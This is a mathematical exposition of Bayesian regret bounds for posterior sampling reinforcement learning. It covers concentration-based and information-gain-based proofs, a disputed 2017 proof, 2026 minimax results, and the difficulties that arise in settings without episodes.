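The main tool is a comparison between a Dirichlet draw and a Gaussian variable. Let $p$ be a draw from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to $n\ge 2$, and let $v$ be a fixed vector with entries between 0 and $H$. Then a Gaussian variable with the same mean as $pv$ and variance $H^2/n$, which does not depend on $S$, is stochastically optimistic for $pv$. This means that the expected value of every increasing convex function is at least as high for the Gaussian variable as for $pv$.

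The proof moves all the weight to the two extreme values. Suppose three next states have values 0, 5 and 20 and Dirichlet parameters 10, 20 and 10. The value 5 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 20, so we give a quarter of its 20 counts to the top state and the rest to the bottom one. The new parameters are 25 and 15, which keep the mean of $pv$ at 7.5 but raise its standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.51. The draw is now a Beta variable, and the matched Gaussian has a larger standard deviation, $20/\sqrt{40}\approx 3.16$. Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums*, later bounded such tail probabilities from both sides by nearly matching Gaussian ones. Their theorem also assumes a fixed vector.

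To use the comparison, Osband and Van Roy write $(\tilde P-P)\tilde V$ as $(\tilde P-\bar P)\tilde V-(P-\bar P)\tilde V$, where $\bar P$ is the posterior mean of the row. The comparison applies to the second term with $\tilde V$ held fixed, because the true row $P$ is independent of the drawn values $\tilde V$ given the history. The first term is difficult because $\tilde P$ and $\tilde V$ come from the same draw.

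Osband and Van Roy recognise that their lemma does not apply directly here. Their remedy is to replace the drawn values by the worst possible ones:

$$(\tilde P-\bar P)\tilde V \;\le\; \max_{v\in[0,H]^S}(\tilde P-\bar P)v.$$

They then argue that, for every fixed $v$, a matched Gaussian is stochastically optimistic for the weighted sum, and they apply the Gaussian bound to the maximum over $v$. This works for two next states, because the maximum is $H$ times the error in one probability. It fails for many states, because the maximising $v$ changes with the draw. With 100 equally likely states, Dirichlet parameters adding up to 1,000, and $H=20$, the matched Gaussian for the error at each fixed $v$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.63, but the maximum averages about 2.5.

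Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2021), in *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits*, believe that the 2017 proof is incorrect because the worst-case vector turns the error into a scaled $\ell_1$ distance, which brings back the $\sqrt S$ factor. Goo and Hong, however, list the 2017 rate among the established guarantees.

The theorem may still hold despite the gap in its proof. The drawn values cannot depend on the errors in a row as freely as the worst-case vector does. In a stage-dependent model whose rows are all independent under the prior, the next-step values at step $h+1$ depend only on rows for steps after $h$. Given the history, they are therefore independent of the drawn row at step $h$, and the comparison for a fixed vector is enough.

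### The conjecture

Osband and Van Roy also conjectured that their own bound was too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. For the same priors, they expected

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{HSAT}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and they expected no algorithm to do better.

The 2017 proof allows each of the $H$ steps an error of order $H/\sqrt n$, as if the agent could lose a whole episode's reward at every step. Osband and Van Roy point out that this is impossible, because once a transition has led to a bad state, little future value is left to lose. When rewards are known, the variances of the next-step values along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2/4$. The average variance per step is therefore at most $H/4$, and a typical one-step error is of order $\sqrt{H/n}$.

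They did not turn this into a proof, and they described an algorithm, Gaussian PSRL, for which the reasoning fails. It plans with the posterior mean and adds independent Gaussian noise to the value of every action at every step. This noise does not come from any MDP, so the variances need not shrink after a bad transition. The 2017 proof also covers this algorithm.

### An empirical row between the two models

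In 2026, Goo and Hong proved the best possible rate for unmodified PSRL under an arbitrary prior. Their main theorem concerns stage-dependent models, so each row is now indexed by a step, a state and an action. The prior can make any rewards and transitions depend on one another, and the reward and next state from a single visit may also be dependent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of next states for the row the agent is visiting, and let $V^*$ be the next-step optimal values in the true model. Since $\pi_k$ is optimal in the drawn model, $\tilde V$ also consists of optimal values. Goo and Hong insert $\hat p$ and $V^*$ into the error:

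$$e^P = \underbrace{(\tilde P-\hat p)\,\tilde V}_{\text{drawn model}} + \underbrace{(\hat p-P)\,V^*}_{\text{true model}} + \underbrace{(\hat p-P)(\tilde V-V^*)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

In the variant of the example with uncertain rewards, left leads to G with probability 0.9 in the drawn model, where G is worth 1, and with probability 0.2 in the true model, where G is worth 0.6. Suppose 30% of the agent's tries of left have landed in G. The drawn-model term is $(0.9-0.3)\times1=0.6$, the true-model term is $(0.3-0.2)\times0.6=0.06$, and the mismatch is $(0.3-0.2)\times(1-0.6)=0.04$. They add up to the one-step error of 0.7.

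The drawn-model and true-model terms each pair a model's transition row with that model's own value function. The mismatch term does not, but the two value functions enter it only through their difference, which should shrink as the agent learns.

### Testing each model along its own values

The drawn-model term still contains a row and values from the same draw. Goo and Hong deal with it through the choice of confidence set. A model $M$ belongs to $C_k$ if it passes three tests for every row and every number $n$ of past visits to it. Two are familiar: the mean reward and each single transition probability must be close to the observed ones. The third test compares the next-step value that $M$ predicts with the average of its own values at the next states the agent observed:

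$$\big|(P_M-\hat p)V^*_M\big| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V^*_M)}{n}} + \frac{CH\beta}{n}.$$

Here $P_M$ is the row in $M$, $V^*_M$ holds the optimal next-step values in $M$, $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is their sample variance over the observed next states, $\beta$ is of order $\log(SAHK)$, and $C$ is a numerical constant.

If the data come from one fixed model $M$, its values $V^*_M$ are constants and only the observed next states are random. The empirical Bernstein inequality, a concentration bound that uses the sample variance, then shows that $M$ passes its own test with high probability, with no factor of $\sqrt S$. Goo and Hong add up the failure probabilities over rows, next states and visit counts, and find that a fixed model fails at least one test during the whole run with probability at most $1/(4K)$. They don't need to sum over models, so the prior may be spread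 over infinitely many.

Concentration for a fixed model and random data shows that each possible true model passes its own tests with high probability, so the true model is likely to lie in $C_k$. Posterior matching gives the same guarantee for the drawn model, because the history determines $C_k$. The proof therefore never has to analyse the dependence between $\tilde P$ and $\tilde V$, which is absent when the model is fixed. Over the whole run, the expected number of episodes in which the true or drawn model lies outside $C_k$ is at most $1/2$, so these failures add at most $H/2$ to the regret.

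The mismatch needs a different bound, because $\tilde V-V^*$ depends on past data even when the true model is fixed. From the tests on single transition probabilities, Goo and Hong derive a bound for all $v$ between $-H$ and $H$:

$$|(\hat p-P)v| \le C\sqrt{\frac{S\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(v)}{n}}+\frac{CSH\beta}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_P(v)$ is the variance of the next state's value under the true row. The $\sqrt S$ is back, but it multiplies the spread of $v$, and for the mismatch that spread is small when the two value functions nearly agree.

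Putting the three bounds together for a row with $n\geq 1$ previous visits gives

$$|e^P| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}\big(\mathrm{Var}_P(\tilde V)+\mathrm{Var}_P(V^*)\big)} + C\sqrt{\frac{S\beta}{n}\mathrm{Var}_P(\tilde V-V^*)} + \frac{CSH\beta}{n}.$$

### Adding up the variances

To sum this bound over all visits, we use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives $\sum\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n} \le \sqrt{\sum 1/n}\,\sqrt{\sum \mathrm{Var}}$. The sum of $1/n$ is at most $SAH(2+\log K)$, because there are $SAH$ rows and the agent visits each at most once per episode. If we knew only that each variance is at most $H^2/4$, the variances could add up to order $H^3K$, and regret could be as large as $\sqrt{SAH^4K}$. By the conjecture's reasoning, the variances should add up to only about $H^2$ per episode.

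Goo and Hong prove this with an identity for any functions $v_1,\dots,v_{H+1}$ that stay fixed during the episode and end with $v_{H+1}=0$. Each conditional variance is the mean of $v_{h+1}(s_{h+1})^2$ minus the square of the mean $Pv_{h+1}$. Summing over the steps and shifting the index of the first part gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{Var}_P(v_{h+1}) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[v_h(s_h)^2-(Pv_{h+1})^2\Big]-v_1(s_1)^2.$$

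In the two-model example, if the agent goes left in model 1, then $v_1=0.9$ in the start state, and $v_2$ is 1 in G and 0 in B. The only variance is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. On the right-hand side, step 1 contributes $0.81-0.81=0$ and step 2 contributes 0.9. Subtracting 0.81 leaves 0.09.

If the functions lie between $-H$ and $H$, then $x^2-y^2\le 2H|x-y|$ turns the identity into a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{Var}_P(v_{h+1}) \le 2H\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H\big|v_h(s_h)-Pv_{h+1}\big|.$$

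The difference $v_h(s_h)-Pv_{h+1}$ is the amount by which the value drops in one step, on average. For optimal values it is essentially the reward the agent collects. Let $e^r=\tilde r-r$ be the reward error, and let $g$ be the value the agent loses at a step by taking the action of $\pi_k$ instead of the truly best one. These losses are never negative, and over an episode their mean total is the episode regret $\Delta_k$. The three value functions in the error bound then give:

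| Values | Drop in one step | Bound on the summed variance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| True, $V^*$ | $r+g$ | $2H^2+2H\Delta_k$ |
| Drawn, $\tilde V$ | $\tilde r+e^P$ | $2H^2+2H\,\mathbb{E}\sum\lvert e^P\rvert$ |
| Difference, $\tilde V-V^*$ | $e^r+e^P-g$ | $2H\big(\mathbb{E}\sum(\lvert e^P\rvert+\lvert e^r\rvert)+\Delta_k\big)$ |

For $V^*$ and $\tilde V$, the rewards contribute up to $2H^2$ in every episode, even if the agent knows the model perfectly. In their difference, the rewards cancel except for the error $e^r$. The variance of the difference is close to zero once the agent's model is accurate and its policy is good.

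This cancellation keeps the extra $\sqrt S$ out of the main term. One could instead bound the variance of $\tilde V-V^*$ by twice the sum of the two separate variances. That would leave a term of order $H^2$ in every episode, or $H^2K$ in total, and the mismatch would then contribute

$$\sqrt{S\cdot SAH\cdot H^2K}=S\sqrt{AH^3K},$$

which is too large by exactly the factor that the proof is meant to remove.

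### Regret on both sides of the inequality

The bound for the difference contains the very errors and regret that the proof is trying to bound. Let $W$ be the expected sum of all absolute one-step errors in episodes where both models lie in $C_k$. Bayesian regret is at most $W+H$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the summation gives

$$W \le \sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2+\sqrt{S^2AH^2\,(W+H)}.$$

$W$ appears on both sides, but only under a square root on the right. For positive $x$ and $y$, $\sqrt{xy}\le (x+y)/2$, so the last term is at most half of $W$ plus half of $S^2AH^2+H$. Moving the half of $W$ to the left leaves a bound without $W$ on the right. For example, if $W\le 1000+\sqrt{100W}$, then $W\le1000+50+W/2$, so $W\le2100$. (Solving exactly would give about 1,370.)

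The result is Goo and Hong's theorem. For every prior and every $K$,

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K)\le C\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\beta L}+C\,S^2AH^2\,\beta L,$$

with $L=2+\log K$. The cost of the mismatch survives only in the term of order $S^2AH^2$, which grows only logarithmically with $K$.

The lower-order term still exceeds the leading term for the first $S^3AH$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants. That is 100,000 episodes with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. With the logarithms included and all constants set to 1, it is about 90 million. Goo and Hong do not compute $C$, so the theorem gives a rate of growth but no numerical forecast. They also note that the best possible regret for short runs is of order $HK$, the most an agent can lose, and that their bound matches the best possible regret only once the lower-order term is negligible.

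The same method extends beyond finite tables of probabilities to linear-mixture MDPs, where known features and an unknown vector with $d$ entries at each step determine the transition probabilities. For known rewards and any joint prior on these vectors, Goo and Hong prove a Bayesian regret bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate for this class.

### A hard random instance is a prior

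For stage-dependent models, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, except in short runs. Worst-case lower bounds do not automatically apply to Bayesian regret, but they are usually proved by drawing a model at random from a family of hard ones and showing that every algorithm has high regret on average over this draw. Its regret on some model in the family must then be at least as high as the average. Since the distribution of the draw is a prior and the average is a Bayesian regret, Goo and Hong get a lower bound at the same rate for the worst prior.

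A simple prior of this kind has two equally likely models. Right leads to G with probability 0.5 in both, as before, while left does so with probability 0.5025 in one and 0.4975 in the other. After 10,000 tries of left, the observed frequency of G has a standard error of 0.005, which equals the distance between the two models, so even the best guess is wrong about 31% of the time. A wrong choice adds 0.0025 to the regret per episode, so any agent, including the Bayes-optimal one, has a Bayesian regret of at least $10{,}000\times0.31\times0.0025\approx7.7$ over 10,000 episodes. For a million episodes, we can choose a gap ten times smaller, and the same calculation gives 77, so the unavoidable regret grows like $\sqrt K$.

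We had to change the prior with $K$ because a fixed gap becomes detectable in a longer run. If the gap stays at 0.0025, an agent that keeps trying left can tell the models apart after a few hundred thousand tries. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a handful of tries is enough. A prior is hard for a given $K$ when it puts its weight on models whose differences are just too small to detect in $K$ episodes but still large enough to reduce the reward. Most priors are not like this, and for them the $\sqrt K$ bound can greatly overstate the regret.

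Gast and colleagues prove an explicit lower bound of the same type for Markovian bandits with $n$ chains of $S$ states each. Episodes have random lengths with mean $1/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is now the discount factor. For every $K\ge16S$, they construct a prior under which every learning algorithm has Bayesian regret at least $\tfrac1{60}\sqrt{SnK/(1-\beta)}$. They describe this as stronger than a minimax lower bound, partly because it holds even for algorithms that use the prior.

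### Stage-independent models and the 2017 conjecture

Since $T=KH$, the stage-dependent rate $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ equals $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The 2017 bound has the same form, but it is for stage-independent models, where the agent can combine what it learns at different steps. The best possible rate for those models is $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, or $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

A stage-independent model is a stage-dependent one whose rows are the same at every step, and Goo and Hong's main theorem allows a prior that puts probability one on such models. The theorem therefore applies to the 2017 setting, but it gives only an $H\sqrt{SAT}$ regret bound because its confidence set counts visits separately for each step.

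In an appendix, Goo and Hong pool the observations of a state-action pair across steps. The value functions still change from step to step, so they test each candidate model along $H$ different value vectors. The sum of $1/n$ then runs over $SA$ pairs instead of $SAH$ rows, which saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the regret. The variance bounds do not change. As in the proof of the 2013 bound, visits to pairs that the agent has rarely seen need separate treatment, and they add a term of order $SAH^2$. For every prior on stage-independent models, the result is

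$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K)=\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH+SAH^2\big).$$

The leading term is the $\sqrt{HSAT}$ of the conjecture, and the prior need not be Dirichlet or independent.

The table lists the rates for unmodified PSRL, omitting logarithms and lower-order terms. One bound, from *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses information gain. In that row, $\lambda\le H+1$ measures the range of the values under the prior, and $T_0$ is a constant that depends on the prior. The same paper also identified an error in the proof of an earlier claimed rate.

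| Source | Models | Prior | Rate in episodes | Rate in steps | Excess over the best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Stage-independent | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 (proof disputed) | Stage-independent | Independent Dirichlet rows | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
| *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023 | Stage-dependent | Independent steps and components, with regularity conditions | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}+T_0$ | $\lambda\sqrt{HSAT}+T_0$ | Up to $\sqrt H$, plus $T_0$ |
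| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Stage-dependent | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | None |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Stage-independent | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | None |

For rewards between 0 and 1, Goo and Hong's result in the last row proves the upper bound that Osband and Van Roy conjectured. The conjecture also allows unbounded sub-Gaussian reward noise, which their result does not formally cover. The extension looks routine, because their proof uses the bound on individual rewards, rather than on mean rewards, only to show that average rewards concentrate, and sub-Gaussian noise satisfies a similar inequality.

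The bound in the last row also proves most of the disputed 2017 theorem, again for bounded rewards. Ignoring logarithms, this bound is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ once $T$ exceeds both $S^3A$ and $H^2SA$. Below $H^2SA$ steps, the 2017 rate holds trivially because it exceeds $T$. The 2017 rate still depends on the original proof between $H^2SA$ and $S^3A$ steps, a range that exists only when there are more states than steps in an episode.

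The second half of the conjecture is that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{HSAT}$ under these priors. An older argument by Bartlett and Tewari suggests a minimax lower bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which would rule out Osband and Van Roy's rate in the worst case, but Osband and Van Roy note that its proof is incorrect. The strongest correct lower bound they knew was the $\sqrt{HSAT}$ of Jaksch and colleagues, and they left open whether it also holds for Bayesian regret under independent Dirichlet priors. Goo and Hong's lower bound does not answer this, because it is for the worst prior of any kind, and that prior need not make the rows independent or give them Dirichlet distributions.

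## Proofs based on information gain

The concentration bounds hold for every prior, but they are the same whether the agent starts out undecided or almost certain which model is true. A second family of proofs gives bounds that depend on the agent's initial uncertainty. If the agent can lose much reward only while it is learning a lot, its total regret is limited, because there is only so much to learn.

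### Entropy and the information ratio

The entropy of a random quantity $Z$ with finitely many possible values is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Z) = -\sum_z \Pr(Z=z)\log\Pr(Z=z).$$

The entropy of $Z$ is zero if $Z$ is certain, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ possible values are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two models has entropy of about 0.693.

The mutual information between $Z$ and an observation $O$ is the average amount by which observing $O$ lowers the entropy of $Z$. We write $I_k(Z;O)$ for the mutual information under the posterior given the history $F_k$. In the first episode of the example, let $Z$ be the true model. If the agent goes left, the entropy falls to 0.474 after G and to 0.349 after B. The average is 0.418, so the information gain from going left is 0.275, while going right gives no information. PSRL goes left half the time, so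 it gains 0.138 on average.

Russo and Van Roy compare this gain with the regret. Their information ratio is the squared expected regret divided by the information gained:

$$\Gamma_k = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid F_k]\big)^2}{I_k(Z; O_k)}.$$

Here $O_k$ consists of the policy $\pi_k$ and everything the agent observes in episode $k$. $Z$ is the learning target, which for Russo and Van Roy is the best action. In the first episode of the example, the ratio is $0.175^2/0.138$, or about 0.22.

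Once a first B has made the greedy agent give up left for good, it has an expected regret of $0.4/9 \approx 0.044$ in every episode and learns nothing, so its ratio is infinite.

### The entropy bound

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number $\Gamma$. Then the expected regret of episode $k$ given the history is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma\, I_k(Z;O_k)}$. Summing over episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

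$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le \sqrt{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^K\sqrt{I_k(Z;O_k)} \le \sqrt{\Gamma K\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^K I_k(Z;O_k)}.$$

Each gain is an expected fall in the entropy of $Z$, so the gains add up to the initial entropy minus the expected entropy after the last episode. Entropy is never negative, so the sum is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(Z)$, and

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le \sqrt{K\,\Gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}(Z)}.$$

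In the two-model example, PSRL's ratio stays below 0.43 for every posterior. With an even prior, the bound is therefore about $0.54\sqrt K$. After 1,000 episodes this is 17, compared with 6,400 from the 2013 theorem.

The derivation works for any agent with a bounded ratio, so the main task is to bound the ratio of a particular agent. For Thompson sampling with one decision per round and rewards that differ by at most 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most $n/2$ for $n$ actions. The ratio can be much smaller if trying one action reveals something about the others. For example, it is at most $d/2$ when rewards are linear in $d$ features, regardless of the number of actions.

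An MDP has too many policies to treat each one as an action, so proofs for MDPs bound the information ratio by analyzing single steps.

### Swapping the agent's policy for the optimal one

Let $\bar M_k$ be the average model, whose mean rewards and transition probabilities are the posterior means given $F_k$. Suppose that under the prior the rewards and transitions at different steps are independent. They then stay independent under every posterior. The probability of a path through the episode is a product with one factor for each step, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. So if a policy $\pi$ is independent of $M^*$ given the history, its value averaged over the posterior equals its value in the average model:

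$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi,M^*) \mid F_k,\pi] = V(\pi,\bar M_k).$$

PSRL's policy $\pi_k$ meets this condition. The history also fixes $\bar M_k$, so $V(\cdot,\bar M_k)$ is a fixed function of policies. By probability matching, $\pi_k$ has the same distribution as the true optimal policy $\pi^*$, so we can swap one for the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi_k,M^*) \mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}[V(\pi_k,\bar M_k) \mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}[V(\pi^*,\bar M_k) \mid F_k].$$

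The expected regret becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^*,M^*) - V(\pi^*,\bar M_k) \mid F_k\big].$$

In the first episode of the example, left leads to G with probability 0.55 in the average model. The optimal policy is equally likely to be left or right. Its value averages $\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.7$ in the true model and $\tfrac12(0.55)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.525$ in the average model. PSRL's expected regret is the difference, 0.175.

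The proofs based on information gain use probability matching to replace the agent's policy with the optimal policy, whereas the concentration proofs used it to replace the unknown optimal value. They then compare the value of the optimal policy under the true model with its value under the posterior mean model.

Independence between steps is essential, because without it the average value can differ from the value of the average model. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability that is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if the action succeeds at two steps in a row. If the same unknown probability applies at both steps, the average value is 1/2. The average model gives each step a success probability of 1/2, so its value is 1/4.

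### Bounding the ratio step by step

Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi^*$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ in the average model. This depends on $M^*$ through $\pi^*$, so it is random. Let $\bar d_h(s,a)$ be its mean given the history. By the expansion into one-step errors,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k\mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h,s,a} d_h(s,a)\,e_h(s,a)\,\Big|\,F_k\Big],$$

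where $e_h(s,a)$ is now the error of the average model at that step, weighted by the true optimal values.

By matching, $\bar d_h(s,a)$ is also the probability that the agent visits the pair in this episode. The agent thus collects data, on average, at the pairs that the optimal policy would visit. But it does not know which of them matter in the true model, and the proof pays for this through another use of Cauchy–Schwarz:

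$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k\mid F_k]\big)^2 \le \underbrace{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_h^2\mid F_k]}{\bar d_h}}_{\text{mismatch factor}}\;\cdot\;\sum_{h,s,a}\bar d_h\,\mathbb{E}[e_h^2\mid F_k].$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds a difference in means by a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the second sum is at most $H^2/2$ times the information the agent expects to gain about the model during the episode. The mismatch factor is at most $SAH$, because $d_h\le1$ implies $\mathbb{E}[d_h^2\mid F_k]\le\bar d_h$. The ratio is therefore at most $SAH^3/2$.

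### Surrogate models and a faulty proof

The remaining factor is the entropy. This ratio bound uses information about the whole model, and a prior over a continuum of models usually has infinite entropy. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, solved the same problem for bandits by grouping the models into cells and measuring information only about which cell contains the true model. The cells are chosen so that acting optimally for one model when another in its cell is true loses at most $\varepsilon$ reward per round. The bound becomes $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}(\text{cell})}+\varepsilon T$. With $d$-dimensional linear rewards, $(1/\varepsilon+1)^d$ cells are enough, so the bound no longer depends on the number of actions.

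For finite MDPs, it is enough to round one number for each state, action and step: the mean reward plus the average value of the next state. The logarithm of the number of cells is therefore of order $SAH$, up to logarithmic factors, although a model has about $S^2AH$ transition probabilities. Together with the ratio above, this gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{K\cdot SAH^3\cdot SAH} = SAH^2\sqrt K.$$

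Hao and Lattimore claimed this rate in 2022. According to *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and Van Roy had already used information gain in 2019 to prove the better rate $H\sqrt{SAT}$, but only for a specific Dirichlet prior and under additional assumptions.

The same 2023 paper found the error in Hao and Lattimore's proof. The proof needs one surrogate model for each cell, in which an independently drawn policy does no better than it does on average across the cell. Otherwise the surrogate problem could have much less regret than the real one. To find such a model, Hao and Lattimore used a lemma that Dong and Van Roy had proved for finite lists of numbers. The lemma does not apply because a cell contains a continuum of models, even when the MDP has few states.

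Using the cell's posterior average as the surrogate fixes this. If the steps are also independent within each cell, an independent policy's value in the surrogate equals its average value across the cell. Without that independence, one can instead pick a suitable model from the cell, because at least one model there gives the policy a value no higher than average.

Hao and Lattimore's separate result for linear MDPs, where known features determine the transitions, has a more serious problem. Their argument sums the transition probabilities over next states before comparing two models. In a finite MDP these sums are always 1, so with known rewards all models would fall into one cell and regret would stay bounded however long the agent played, which contradicts the lower bounds.

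### The 2023 bound and its starting time

The repaired proof also improves the ratio. As the posterior concentrates on the true model, $d_h(s,a)$ varies less and less, and each term $\mathbb{E}[d_h^2\mid F_k]/\bar d_h$ approaches $d_h$ itself. The visit probabilities at each step add up to 1, so the mismatch factor falls from $SAH$ towards $H$. The paper also replaces the range $H$ by the value diameter $\lambda$, roughly the largest difference between the optimal values of two states, plus the spread of a single reward. The result is

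$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) = \tilde O\big(\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}\big)+T_0.$$

If the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps, then $\lambda\le D+1$. For $H=100$ and $D=4$, the leading term is at most half the worst-case rate $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

The theorem has three main conditions. The steps must be independent under the prior, with rewards independent of transitions. The data that PSRL collects must eventually identify the true model (posterior consistency). Finally, the optimal policy of almost every model must visit every state-action pair at every step with positive probability (positive occupancy).

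Consistency can fail when learning is unnecessary. Suppose the agent knows that left leads to G with probability 0.9 and is unsure only whether right does so with probability 0.5 or 0.4. PSRL always goes left, so it has no regret but never learns which probability is correct for right.

Positive occupancy is more restrictive, because an ordinary optimal policy takes only one action in each state. In the two-model example, let $p$ be the posterior probability of model 1. The optimal policy visits left with probability 1 if model 1 is true and 0 otherwise, so left contributes $p/p=1$ to the mismatch factor. Right also contributes 1, so the sum stays at 2 however close $p$ gets to 0 or 1. In the paper's example of a case that meets the condition, the agent can use only policies that take every action with some small probability, and regret is measured against the best of these policies.

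$T_0$ covers the time before the ratio gets close to its limit. Suppose every policy in the example must take the less favoured action 1% of the time, and model 1 is true. When the posterior probability of model 2 has fallen to 1%, the action right still contributes 0.5 to the mismatch factor, compared with 0.01 in the limit. According to the paper, $T_0$ can be large and may dominate the bound in practice, but the paper gives no formula for it. $T_0$ also depends on the prior, so the theorem is of little use for the hard priors that set the minimax rate, whose models are too similar for the posterior to settle within $K$ episodes.

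### Worst cases from two different priors

Goo and Hong show that a bound for all priors that uses the largest possible ratio and the largest possible entropy can be far too pessimistic, because the two maxima may belong to different priors.

In their example, the agent first moves at random to one of $A$ states. In each of these, one of the $A$ actions earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. Under a shared prior, the same action is right in every state, and all $A$ actions are equally likely to be it. Under an independent prior, each state has its own right action, which is action 1 or action 2 with equal probability. For $A=100$, with the list of right actions as the target, the numbers are:

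| Prior | Largest ratio | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 17.5 | 4.6 | 81 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 69.3 | 25 |
| Largest of each | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,213 |

There is little to learn under the shared prior, but each failure rules out only one of the 100 actions. The independent prior leaves much more to learn, although one visit to a state reveals everything there is to learn about it. Combining the two maxima gives a regret bound almost 4 times as large as the larger of the two correct bounds, and 27 times as large with 10,000 actions.

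This does not refute the 2023 theorem or the entropy bound, which holds for each prior with its own ratio and entropy. An information-based proof of the minimax rate for every prior remains possible if it bounds the ratio and entropy together rather than separately. Goo and Hong's proof uses neither. Their example covers the right actions, the optimal policy and the full model as targets, since each determines the others there. It does not cover coarser targets that omit some of this information.

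### Informative priors

The entropy bound shrinks when the agent knows a lot at the start. If the prior probability of model 1 is 1/1000, the entropy is 0.008, and the bound after 1,000 episodes falls from 17 to 1.8. Russo and Van Roy give the example of finding the shortest route through a network, where one may expect routes with fewer links to be quicker. Earlier regret bounds for bandits almost never reflected such expectations. The entropy bound also applies from any point in a run, with the current posterior as the prior, so it can be used to estimate the benefit of historical data.

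The published bounds for finite MDPs lose most of this advantage because they replace the entropy of the cell with the logarithm of the number of cells, which is the same for every prior. The proofs do not need this step, and keeping the entropy would make the leading term smaller for informative priors, although $T_0$ would remain.

Even with the entropy, the bound grows like $\sqrt K$, while PSRL's regret in the two-model example grows only like $\log K$. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for an agent that gains information evenly over all $K$ episodes and incurs some regret for it in each one. In the example, PSRL learns most of what it needs the first few times it tries left.

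## Where the argument breaks when episode lengths depend on the data

Every regret bound so far relies on a reset after $H$ steps, but many tasks have no resets. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Theocharous, Wen and colleagues, 2017) mentions sequential recommendations, manufacturing robots and queue control. In such a task the agent has one long run and must decide when to draw a new model. If that decision depends on the data, the proof step that removes the unknown optimal value from the regret can fail.

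### Regret without resets

Without episodes, we judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. In this section $V(\pi, M)$ stands for that average and $V^*(M)$ for the largest average that any policy achieves in $M$. Regret after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V^*(M^*) - r_t\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and Bayesian regret is again its average. Agrawal and Jia point out a difficulty that resets hide. In an episodic task the agent and the benchmark start each episode in the same state, but without resets their paths can diverge completely.

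*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, a 2016 note by Osband and Van Roy, gives an extreme case called "heaven and hell". The agent starts in a state with two actions, one leading to heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to hell, where it earns nothing. Each action is equally likely to be the good one, and the agent can learn which only by making an irreversible choice. Any algorithm therefore sends the agent to hell with probability 1/2, so its expected regret is at least $T/2$. If the environment reset every $H$ steps, the agent would incur regret of at most $H$ in the first episode and then choose correctly.

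Regret bounds therefore need an assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy. In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. In all three, $V^*(M)$ does not depend on the starting state. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that average-reward bounds generally require such assumptions and often depend on them explicitly.

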